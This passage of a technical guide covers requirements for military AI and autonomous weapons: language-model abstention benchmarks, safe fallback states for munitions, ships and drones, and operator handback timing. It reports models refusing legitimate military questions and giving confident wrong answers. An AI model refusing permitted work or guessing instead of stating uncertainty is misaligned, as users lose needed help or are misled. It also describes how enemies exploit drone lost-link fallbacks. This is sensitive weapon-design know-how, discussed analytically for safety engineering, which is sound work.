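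*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found that whether a statement was true affected models' readings of probability terms much more than people's. A tool might therefore present a doubtful claim as more certain than its source did because the claim fits the model's training data. The simplest protection is to require the tool to copy each source's probability term word for word and name the scale the source used.

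### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace confident falsehoods partly to a model's initial training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from that training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An enemy battery's position this morning isn't in the training text at all, so the tool has to take it from the reports.

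Later training could teach the model to decline to answer, but the usual scoring discourages this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most.

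They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering beats declining when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

which is the same as $p>t$. A target of 75% means a penalty of 3 points, and a target of 90% means 9. This is Chow's rule again, with $t$ as the threshold.

### Whether models decline

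*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others lacked a necessary detail. The researchers created some of the questions with missing details by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, made models worse at it. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt, but their final answers were still definite. Instructions describing when to abstain helped, without causing many unnecessary abstentions.

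The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, but a later paper found the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. After reinforcement learning on such questions, one model noticed that information was missing in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%. Models trained to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it declined almost every time they noticed missing information. Testers should therefore grade the final answer, since an officer may never read the reasoning.

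Reasoning training does not have to reduce abstention. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model full reward for a right answer, none for a wrong one and an intermediate reward for declining to answer. On hard competition mathematics, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have declined to answer at least 73% of the problems.

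The model stayed cautious on AbstentionBench, where it scored 0.677 on a measure that penalizes both missed and needless abstentions, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size. But an ordinary training method with the same kind of reward could produce a model that declined everything, so a language model needs a coverage floor as much as the drone does.

By late 2026, the leading models differed widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on difficult factual questions and scores them by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. It also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%.

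The published scores imply these approximate results for two other models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but when it did not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. With a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, as a 90% confidence target implies, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 18 points per 100 questions and Claude Fable 5.1 about −130. Claude Fable 5.1 might guess less if its instructions stated the penalty.

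Progress has still been fast. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero on an easier version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2025). But these questions test what a model can recall from training, so a tool that answers from a folder of reports needs a separate test.

### Ignorance and refusal

A model may also decline because its developer trained it to avoid certain subjects. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for abstaining: nobody could answer the question, this model can't answer it correctly, or the model should not answer it on safety or ethical grounds. Only the third is a policy refusal, and military questions are especially likely to prompt one.

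FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured refusals with 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote. They tested 31 public models and 3 military ones, and separately counted policy refusals, evasive answers, statements that the model lacked the information, and blank replies. Policy refusal rates ranged from about 26% to 98.2%. No model reported a lack of information on more than 0.8% of the questions.

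A staff should expect lower refusal rates in ordinary work, because the veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes military models. Newer models may also behave differently. But the results show that general-purpose models can refuse many legitimate military questions.

A second set of 1,047 questions, generated by a language model, shows why refusals and abstentions must be counted separately. Many of these questions contain invented terms or omit something essential, such as which aircraft carrier is meant. The model gpt-oss-120b refused 98.9% of them on policy grounds and never reported a lack of information. A test that counted every non-answer as an abstention would rate it as nearly perfect at recognizing unanswerable questions. The model also refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions.

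The way evaluators count refusals can change a model's ranking. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Claude Fable 5 refused a question, the testing company Vals AI passed the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The two models together scored 93.18% on graduate-level science questions. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. A staff tool could use the same kind of backup, but it should record which model wrote each answer.

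If the screen shows "No information available" after a policy refusal, the officer who asked about the battery may conclude that no report mentions it. The tool should show a different message for each outcome, because each requires a different next step.

| Message | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Not in the reports" | The tool searched the reports and found no answer | Request more reports or new reconnaissance |
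| "Reports conflict" | Two or more reports give different answers | Have an analyst compare the sources |
| "Policy refusal" | A rule in the model or the tool blocks the request | Ask a person or an approved backup model |
| "Tool error" | The tool returned nothing | Try again, then report the fault |

FitzGerald and colleagues argue that military models should never refuse a legitimate query. Some refusals may still be desirable, for example when a user asks for material above his or her clearance. The program should list these cases in its specification and test that the tool refuses them and answers all other queries.

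### Two requirements for a summarizing tool

The first requirement, with illustrative figures as in the earlier examples, covers sources: "The tool shall link every factual claim in a summary to a supporting passage of at most three sentences. Analysts shall check 59 summaries, each of a different set of reports, and shall find that every factual claim is linked to a passage that supports it. The summaries shall contain at least 90% of the key facts the analysts listed beforehand."

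Without the limit on passage length, the developer could link every claim to a 40-page report. The list of key facts stops the tool from passing with summaries that leave out nearly everything. Software can check that a link works, but a person should judge whether the passage supports the claim.

The requirement counts whole summaries because a good score for individual claims can be misleading. If 98% of claims are properly supported and errors are independent, only about 67% of 20-claim summaries will have no unsupported claims. Artificial Analysis describes a similarly strict legal test in which a single material hallucination voids the whole piece of work. As with the 59 launcher labels in snow, a perfect result would support a rate of at least 95%. A link to a report doesn't prove that the report is right, so the officer still has to judge the source.

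The other requirement tests whether the tool abstains only when the reports lack an answer: "On 300 questions that the reports do not answer, the tool shall reply 'Not in the reports' at least 292 times. On 300 questions that they do answer, it shall give that reply at most 8 times and a correct, linked answer at least 270 times. Policy refusals and blank replies shall count as failures in both groups, and testers shall report each separately."

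If 292 of 300 replies are correct, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%. The second group of questions serves as the coverage floor. The questions should cover many places and units, for the same reason that the drone's testers count vehicles rather than frames.

Testers can create some of the unanswerable questions by removing the relevant passage from the reports, much as Kirichenko and colleagues did with mathematics problems. Testers can also ask about military units that do not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that a model's behavior on invented concepts reliably predicts its behavior on rare real ones, and an obscure enemy battalion is a rare real concept.

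Tests need separate questions for damaged and contradictory reports. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three models that handle both images and text. They abstained when evidence was absent, but tried to reconcile evidence that was degraded or contradictory. If one patrol reports a battery at a bridge and another reports the same battery 10 kilometers away at the same time, the tool should answer "Reports conflict" and link to both reports. It fails if it claims without evidence that the battery moved between the two places, even if both links work.

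"Not in the reports" can also mislead if the tool searched the wrong folder or if the latest report arrived a minute after the search. The message should therefore state what the tool searched, such as "Not in the 214 reports received by 13:40." An officer is less likely to take this message as evidence that no battery is there.

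## Defining a safe state for a weapon

A weapon that develops a fault often has no harmless state to default to. A factory robot can usually stop, because a motionless arm rarely hurts anyone. But a ship that holds fire may lose sailors to a missile, a drone that flies home may leave troops without cover, and a munition that stops flying falls on whatever is below. The requirement writer therefore has to find the least harmful response to each failure in each part of the mission.

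### A procedure

1. List the failures. The hazard analysis should supply most of them, such as a lost link, false navigation data, a failed sensor, invalid scores or a low battery. The list should include failure of the monitor itself.
2. List the states the weapon can reach. The usual candidates are to continue, hold fire, loiter, return, divert, disarm or self-destruct. Asking a person is another candidate while there is a working link and enough time.
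3. Divide the mission into phases. For each phase, ask whom each state could harm: the weapon's own crew, troops who depend on it, civilians nearby, or whoever finds the wreck.
4. Choose the least harmful state, and a backup in case the weapon cannot reach it. A drone with a dead engine cannot return to base.
5. Give every temporary state a time limit and a next step.

Requirements writers can easily forget to specify how loitering ends, because loitering looks safe. Suppose a munition with 40 minutes of battery loses its link after 20 minutes. If the nearest empty ground is 8 minutes away and the program requires 2 minutes in reserve, the munition can circle for only 10 minutes. If it doesn't then leave for the empty ground, it will come down wherever the battery runs out.

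### A loitering munition after launch

Many loitering munitions cannot land, so returning to base may not be an option. The table lists a suggested response to a lost link in each phase.

| Phase | Suggested state | Who is still at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing away from the launch crew | Keep the warhead unarmed and come down in a cleared area | The crew, if the area is not clear |
| Searching, with no target chosen | Loiter for a set time, then fly to a ditching point | Troops who needed the strike |
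| Flying to a target the operator chose | Continue only within the approved time and area | Civilians who have arrived since the operator looked |
| Last seconds of the dive | Continue | Anyone close to the target |

Late in a munition's dive, breaking off can be worse than continuing. At 60 meters a second, a munition that breaks off two seconds before impact is only 120 meters from its target and may hit a house behind it. The specification should therefore set the last point at which the munition is allowed to break off, based on how sharply it can turn.

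Whoever writes the requirement also has to choose what the weapon does at the ditching point. Self-destruction scatters fragments, which may be acceptable in an empty field. Disarming avoids the explosion but leaves behind explosives that a child or an enemy could find.

### A ship's missile defense

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the US frigate *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, but the crew had it on standby, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. The captain explained in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile.

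After the attack, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that 290 people were killed.

The cruiser's crew had first labeled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile". In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Adm. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the captain would have had to treat an aircraft with that label like an F-14. On that view, the default label for unidentified aircraft could have led to the shootdown even if the crew had not mistaken the airliner for an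 F-14.

A program can calculate when holding fire becomes the riskier choice. Let $p$ be the probability that an approaching aircraft or missile is attacking. Let $B$ be the harm that firing would prevent if it is, and $W$ the harm that firing would do if it is not. Holding fire has the higher expected harm when

$$pB > (1-p)W, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{W}{W+B}$$

Suppose firing would prevent 80% of the deaths from an attack. For an attack like the one on the *Stark*, $B$ is about 30 lives. For one that would kill 300 sailors, it is 240. The break-even probability then depends on what the contact might be if it is not attacking:

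| If it is not an attack, it is | Break-even, attack would kill 37 | Break-even, attack would kill 300 |
|---|---|---|
| An airliner with 290 people | 91% | 55% |
| A friendly jet with a crew of two | 6% | 1% |
| An airliner one time in ten, otherwise a two-seat jet | 51% | 11% |

A fixed threshold for "hostile" would therefore be wrong in most situations. The calculation counts all lives equally and leaves out the risk of starting a war. It does not replace the laws of war, which protect civilians in ways a comparison of expected deaths does not account for.

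The probability of an attack can change within minutes. The Naval Institute counts 330 similar Iraqi missions in the nine months before the *Stark* attack, none of which had hit a US warship. On that record, the chance that any one flight would attack was well under 1%, so it made sense to keep the ship's Phalanx gun in manual mode. Then the attacking jet's radar locked on to the ship seven minutes before the first missile hit, and three minutes later the jet turned toward it. The Naval Institute argues that the watch officer should have switched the Phalanx to automatic when the jet turned, although the missiles may have approached through the gun's blind zone.

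There are also useful states between firing and holding fire. Three days earlier, another Iraqi jet had approached the destroyer *Coontz*. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, loaded a missile and armed the launchers for chaff, which confuses radar. The jet never turned toward the ship. These steps do little harm if the aircraft is not a threat, so their break-even probability is much lower than for firing. They also give a captain time that he may badly need. The aircraft approaching the *Vincennes* closed at 5 to 6 miles a minute, so waiting 30 seconds for another reply let it come almost 3 miles closer.

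A failed identification system should also trigger a change of state. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, the data link between ships and aircraft had gone down for about three hours that evening, and the system that identifies friendly aircraft had a history of faults. Investigators blamed, among other things, a "false belief" that both were working. For almost five minutes after the first report of the shooting, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing.

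Holding all fire would also have been unsafe, because the carrier group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. A narrower fallback could be: "If the identification system fails its self-test, then the ship shall display 'Friend identification unreliable' within 1 second and require a second source before firing at any contact on a return route for friendly aircraft." The normal rules would still apply to contacts elsewhere. The crew would need a separate, faster rule for a missile on the return route, because one of the jets had been misidentified as a cruise missile.

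### An armed drone that has lost its link

Returning to base is a sensible first choice for an armed drone, but it doesn't always work. In April 2009, a US Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact, failed to return and crashed, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Another Predator lost contact and disappeared the following month, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009).

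In September 2009, operators lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone, on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says a crewed aircraft brought the drone down because the drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), relaying a New York Times report based on leaked documents, adds that an F-15E fighter destroyed the drone's engine with a missile. An operator then regained the link and steered the drone into a mountainside. The Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries.

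The last safe state in that case depended on a fighter being close enough. A program could fit a separate device that brings the aircraft down before it crosses a border, but such a device could also destroy a healthy aircraft by mistake. The requirement would need to limit both false activations and failures to activate. It would also need to specify what the aircraft does if the link returns, since the Reaper's controller could still choose where it crashed.

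As with a loitering munition, the safe state depends on the phase of the strike. If a drone loses its link to the crew before releasing a missile, it can usually hold fire, although troops under attack may suffer as a result. If the missile is already following the drone's laser spot, switching off the laser would leave the missile unguided. The drone should therefore keep the spot on the approved target or move it to empty ground that the crew chose before the strike.

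A sound fallback can fail because of one badly timed message. On August 2, 2010, the Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the Navy had programmed it to return to base, but it instead flew into restricted airspace near Washington. It was about 40 miles from the city, and operators regained control after about 20 minutes, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

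The Navy blamed a software fault. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine and caused it to abandon the routine. The helicopter did still broadcast a code, as part of its fallback, to tell air traffic controllers that it had lost its link. The requirement for an armed drone should include this kind of message, because people outside the program may have to clear the airspace.

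### When an enemy triggers the fallback

An enemy who knows how a drone responds to a lost link can trigger that response by jamming the link. In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, a US stealth surveillance drone. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor (*Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*) that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot. He said they then sent false GPS signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan.

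US officials rejected this account. Fox News' *US data in Iranian hands after downed drone* reports, citing unnamed officials, that a CIA review attributed the loss to a fault in one of the drone's data streams, but that investigators could not reproduce the fault. Some aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by inertial sensors, which measure its own motion and do not need GPS. Both sides had reasons to favor their version, and the public evidence does not show which is right.

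In the American version, the drone's software was supposed to erase its intelligence data after a malfunction, but Fox News reported that the faulty data stream might have prevented this. If so, one fault disabled both the aircraft and the safeguard meant for malfunctions. A fallback should share as few parts as possible with the system whose failure it is meant to handle.

Even without false GPS signals, an enemy can disrupt surveillance with brief jamming. The surveillance drone in the earlier example flies to a holding point after 10 seconds without a valid signal. If the point is 15 minutes away and the drone has to reach it before returning, headquarters loses half an hour of video to 10 seconds of jamming. The enemy could keep the road unwatched by jamming for less than 1% of the time. If the drone turned back as soon as its link returned, the enemy would have to jam for much longer,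 which would make the jammer easier to find.

Other changes make the fallback harder to exploit:

- The crew can choose among several holding points before each flight, so that an enemy does not know where to wait.
- The drone can compare GPS with its inertial sensors. If those drift by up to 2 kilometers an hour, a false shift of 20 kilometers in an hour will stand out, but one of 1 kilometer will not.
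- The drone can refuse to land automatically unless a camera or radio beacon confirms the location.

These measures should make the drone less predictable to the enemy but not to its own side. Testers and air traffic controllers still need to know every permitted route.

Choosing a safe state is harder for an armed system, because if a munition always holds fire when it loses its link, a jammer protects every target within range. Developers therefore have a reason to let the munition continue alone, but it may then attack after the situation on the ground has changed. Limiting it to a target the operator has already chosen, for a few minutes and in a small area, reduces this risk and preserves part of the military benefit. Letting the munition search for new targets would make it an autonomous weapon, which generally needs senior approval.

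### Treaty rules for mines and torpedoes

International law has required some weapons to fail safely since Hague Convention VIII of 1907. The convention requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, which is in effect an early lost-link rule. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes if they miss.

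Modern rules on landmines add failure rates. Mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or missiles must have mechanisms for self-destruction and self-deactivation, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* requires strict compliance with the limits in its technical annex. For anti-personnel mines delivered this way, the annex sets two:

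- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- With the self-deactivation backup, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 1,000 of these mines, up to 100 may remain after 30 days, but at most one may still work after 120 days. If the self-destruct mechanism leaves all 100, the backup may fail in at most one of them, or 1%.

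Having two mechanisms also reduces the number of trials needed. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Showing rates below 10% for one mechanism and 1% for the other takes only 29 and 299, although confidence in the combined result is slightly lower. The two rates can be combined this way only if the mechanisms fail independently. Self-deactivation typically relies on a part such as a battery running down, and this dependence is helpful because a dead battery that may prevent self-destruction also disables the mine.

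These treaty rules do not apply to armed drones, and the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines. A requirement writer can still copy the form of the treaty rules, which specify a trigger, a harmless state, a deadline and a maximum failure rate. A requirement for a loitering munition might read: "Of munitions that have not exploded within 2 hours of launch, at most one in 1,000 shall still be able to detonate by its own fuze."

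### A simple controller that overrides a complex one

In run-time assurance, a simple controller can override a learned one. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems calls the simple controller a deterministic "wrapper", meaning that it always gives the same response to the same inputs. The wrapper only has to detect that the result of the learned controller's decision is about to break a limit, so it can work without an explanation of how that decision was made.

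The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system works in a similar way, although it overrides a human pilot instead of learned software. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard, and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began fielding it in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

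False alarms were a central concern because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. The designers ranked three goals: first do no harm, then do not get in the pilot's way, then prevent collisions. The system therefore acts later than an alert pilot normally would, and the pilot can override it. Acting this late means it may fail to prevent some crashes, a risk the designers accepted to keep pilots' trust. Alarms that go off too often can lead people to turn them off. On the *Stark*, a sailor had switched off the audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him from other work.

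A monitor that checks constantly needs an extremely low false alarm rate. At ten checks a second, it makes 720,000 checks during a 20-hour flight. If each check has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the flight is about 51%. Requiring several failed checks in a row reduces false alarms from momentary glitches but delays the response.

The wrapper also has to act early enough for its maneuver to work. Suppose an armed drone flies straight toward a border at 50 meters a second, and its simple controller turns it away with a 30-degree bank. The drone gets about 440 meters closer during the turn, and a 3-second delay adds 150, so the wrapper must act at least 590 meters from the border. With a tailwind of 15 meters a second, that distance grows to about 860 meters, and a fixed limit of 600 meters would be too short.

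This approach suits limits that simple software can check, such as a border, a time limit or a list of protected sites. Such software cannot easily check whether a vehicle is a launcher, because that requires another recognizer. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, climbing is nearly always safer than continuing, but most weapons lack such a reliably safe action. For example, a wrapper for a ship's guns can hold fire, but that may be more dangerous than firing.

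The guidebook cautions that run-time assurance adds complexity, uses computing power and needs its own verification. Learned software may also trigger the wrapper far more often than a pilot would. If an armed drone reaches its limits dozens of times per flight, testers need to examine repeated switching between the two controllers as well as single takeovers.

### Testing fallbacks by injecting faults

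Waiting for real faults is a poor way to test a fallback. Fire Scouts had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident because the fault appeared only when a command arrived at the wrong moment during a lost link. The guidebook recommends a test interface that lets testers change sensor readings, insert software faults and override controls. Its list of failures to test includes race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

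Sending commands at random times is an inefficient way to find such a fault. Suppose a command causes trouble only if it arrives within a particular 50-millisecond window during a 10-second routine. One hundred commands sent at random times have about a 39% chance of hitting the window at least once, and testers would need 598 to reach a 95% chance. If they instead send the command 25 milliseconds later in each run, they are sure to hit the window within 400 runs, which a simulator can complete overnight.

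For an armed drone, a basic set of tests might include these:

| Injected fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Cut the link just before missile release | The drone holds fire |
| Cut the link after missile release | The laser follows the approved plan |
| Restore the link halfway to the holding point | The drone accepts only authenticated commands and reports its state |
| Shift the GPS position gradually | The drone rejects GPS before the error exceeds the agreed limit |
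| Send a valid command as the fallback starts | The command does not cancel the fallback unless the operator explicitly asks for that |
| Stop the monitor | A separate timer detects the silence and starts the fallback |
| Block the first-choice safe state | The drone uses its backup |

Testers should repeat each test in every phase where the fault could occur. Testing eight faults in five phases takes 40 runs, and testing all pairs of those faults takes another 140. Pairs matter because an enemy may jam the link and falsify GPS at the same time, and because a single power failure can disable several parts at once. If the order of the two faults matters, the pairs take 280 runs instead of 140.

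Most of these runs should be done in simulation, followed by tests on the real processor and a smaller number of flights with an inert warhead. The guidebook cautions that injected faults may not be as complex as real conditions. For example, a simulated link failure might cut the signal cleanly, while real jamming makes it come and go. Testers should therefore vary the signal strength and include interruptions just shorter than the 10-second trigger.

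Anyone with access to the test interface could misuse it to falsify sensor readings or override controls. The program should therefore remove it from the fielded weapon or lock it, then repeat the main fallback tests on that final version.

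## Handing control back under time pressure

A fallback that returns control to a person is safe only if the person has time to take over. If a ship's radar detects a missile 6 kilometers away, closing at 300 meters a second, the missile will hit in 20 seconds. If the ship's automated defense takes 12 of those seconds to determine that it cannot identify the contact, the operator has 8 seconds left to take over and respond.

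In practice the operator has less, because the ship has to fire before the missile arrives. The time left is

$$t_{\text{operator}} = \frac{R-R_{\min}}{v} - t_{\text{system}}$$

Here $R$ is the distance at detection, $R_{\min}$ is the distance at which firing becomes too late, $v$ is the closing speed and $t_{\text{system}}$ is the time from detection to the alert. If the gun must open fire before the missile comes within 900 meters, the 8 seconds shrink to 5.

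| Time from detection to alert | Left for the operator at 300 m/s | Left for the operator at 600 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 15 seconds | 6.5 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 11 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 12 seconds | 5 seconds | None |

The requirement "The system shall alert the operator when it cannot identify a contact" would permit every result in this table, including the worst one, in which the alarm sounds two seconds after the missile hits.

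### The steps of a handback

A handback has five steps. The system detects that it has reached its limit and alerts the operator, who then has to understand the situation, decide and act. The developer controls how long the system's two steps take, so the specification should set a time limit for them separately from the operator's steps.

Designers often make a system wait before it reports uncertainty, so that momentary glitches don't trigger a handback. Suppose the system checks a contact every 2 seconds and reports uncertainty only after six failed checks in a row, which takes 12 seconds. If each check has an independent 10% chance of failing because of a glitch, any given six checks will all fail by chance one time in a million. Waiting for only three failures saves 6 seconds but raises that chance to one in a thousand. A program that shortens this delay should therefore also limit false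 handbacks.

### How long drivers take

The largest body of evidence on taking over from automation comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from a takeover request, or an event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times, one for each group and condition, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

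The drivers with the longest average response time had a 60-second countdown, and people tend to use the time they have, so that average does not show how fast they could have responded. When a collision was at most 8 seconds away or drivers were told to react as fast as possible, the average was 2.25 seconds.

Several conditions changed the average considerably:

| Condition | Effect on average takeover time |
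|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| A sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, sound or vibration, and anticipation each rest on five or fewer studies.

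These effects can add up. In a statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to all the data, a typical urgent takeover takes 2.15 seconds. The model's average rises to about 4 seconds if the driver is holding a device, has to consider other traffic and gets no audible request.

Even when the average response time is 4 seconds, some operators may take longer than the ship operator's 8 seconds, because a few responses are much slower than average. Zhang and colleagues also found that response times varied more in conditions with longer averages. If individual times average 4 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, and follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for reaction times, then 4% of operators would take longer than 8 seconds and 24% would take longer than 5. The slowest 1% would take more than 10.7 seconds.

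Zhang and colleagues make the same point about cars, where collisions depend on the slowest responses. The published averages also leave out drivers who never responded. A quick response can also be a poor one, since some studies found that drivers with little time braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to set a safe time limit, though they cite two earlier reviews that suggested one. One review judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other judged 10 seconds adequate.

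### Operators who supervise several vehicles

A military operator may be supervising several machines when one of them needs help. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) estimated how many drones one person can control. When the simulation included the time that drones spend waiting for the operator, the estimate fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. It fell by 36% even under management by exception, in which the software carries out its plan unless the operator objects. A plan to give each operator 12 drones would have to be cut to about 8 under management by exception, and to about 4 in the worst case.

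Too little work also causes problems. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues), participants supervised simulated vehicles for four hours and had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. Their reactions to events generally became faster during the session even as their attention declined, so a test that measured only reaction time would not have detected the decline.

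### What carries over to weapons

The factors that speed up or slow down drivers' responses probably affect weapon operators in the same direction. An operator is likely to respond faster to a sound than to a symbol on a crowded screen, faster with free hands than while holding a radio, and faster in later drills than the first time. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which drivers needed more time to move their arms into position than to perceive and process the request. The control that an operator needs when taking over should therefore be within easy reach.

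The takeover times measured in driving studies do not apply directly to military operators. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and most drivers have practiced braking for years. A driver who takes over can also look through the windshield, whereas a ship's operator may depend on the same radar picture that the software could not interpret. Braking is usually a reasonable first response to a hazard on the road, but an operator facing an unidentified contact has no comparable default, as the *Stark* and *Vincennes* cases show.

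A navy can select and train its weapon operators, limit the length of their watches and put two people on the task. These measures might make a crew faster than ordinary drivers at taking back control, but only a test of that crew can show by how much.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French air accident investigation agency BEA, found that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and sounded an alarm. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit.

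| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly after the copilot at the controls raises the nose |
| About 10 seconds | Both copilots remark on the loss of speed readings |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 90 seconds | The captain comes back to the cockpit |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

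In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the copilot mostly kept it raised.

The autopilot's shutdown was justified because its data were no longer reliable. An alert signaled the shutdown, and the copilot took the controls within seconds. By the measure used in the driving studies, this was a fast and successful takeover. The pilots then had over four minutes, far more than any of the drivers, but never understood what had happened. The original fault made the speed on the left-hand display wrong for only 29 seconds and the speed on the right-hand one wrong for about a minute at most.

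The aircraft's computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message telling the pilots this. The screen listed consequences instead, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also showed a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even if the aircraft was still stalling, because the software then treated the wing-angle readings as invalid.

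The pilots' skill does not fully explain the accident. BEA found that the copilot's control inputs were inappropriate, but neither copilot had practiced flying by hand at high altitude or handling unreliable airspeed there. In other cases of lost airspeed during cruise, BEA found that crews never carried out the emergency maneuver for it, and that nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. The designers had assumed that a crew would steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. BEA concluded that a surprised crew can lose both abilities at once.

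When a weapon system hands control back, its alert should give the cause as well as the consequence. "Radar data conflict, cannot identify contact" gives the operator more information than "Automatic mode off". If a warning stops because its data became invalid, the screen should show this, or operators will assume the danger has passed.

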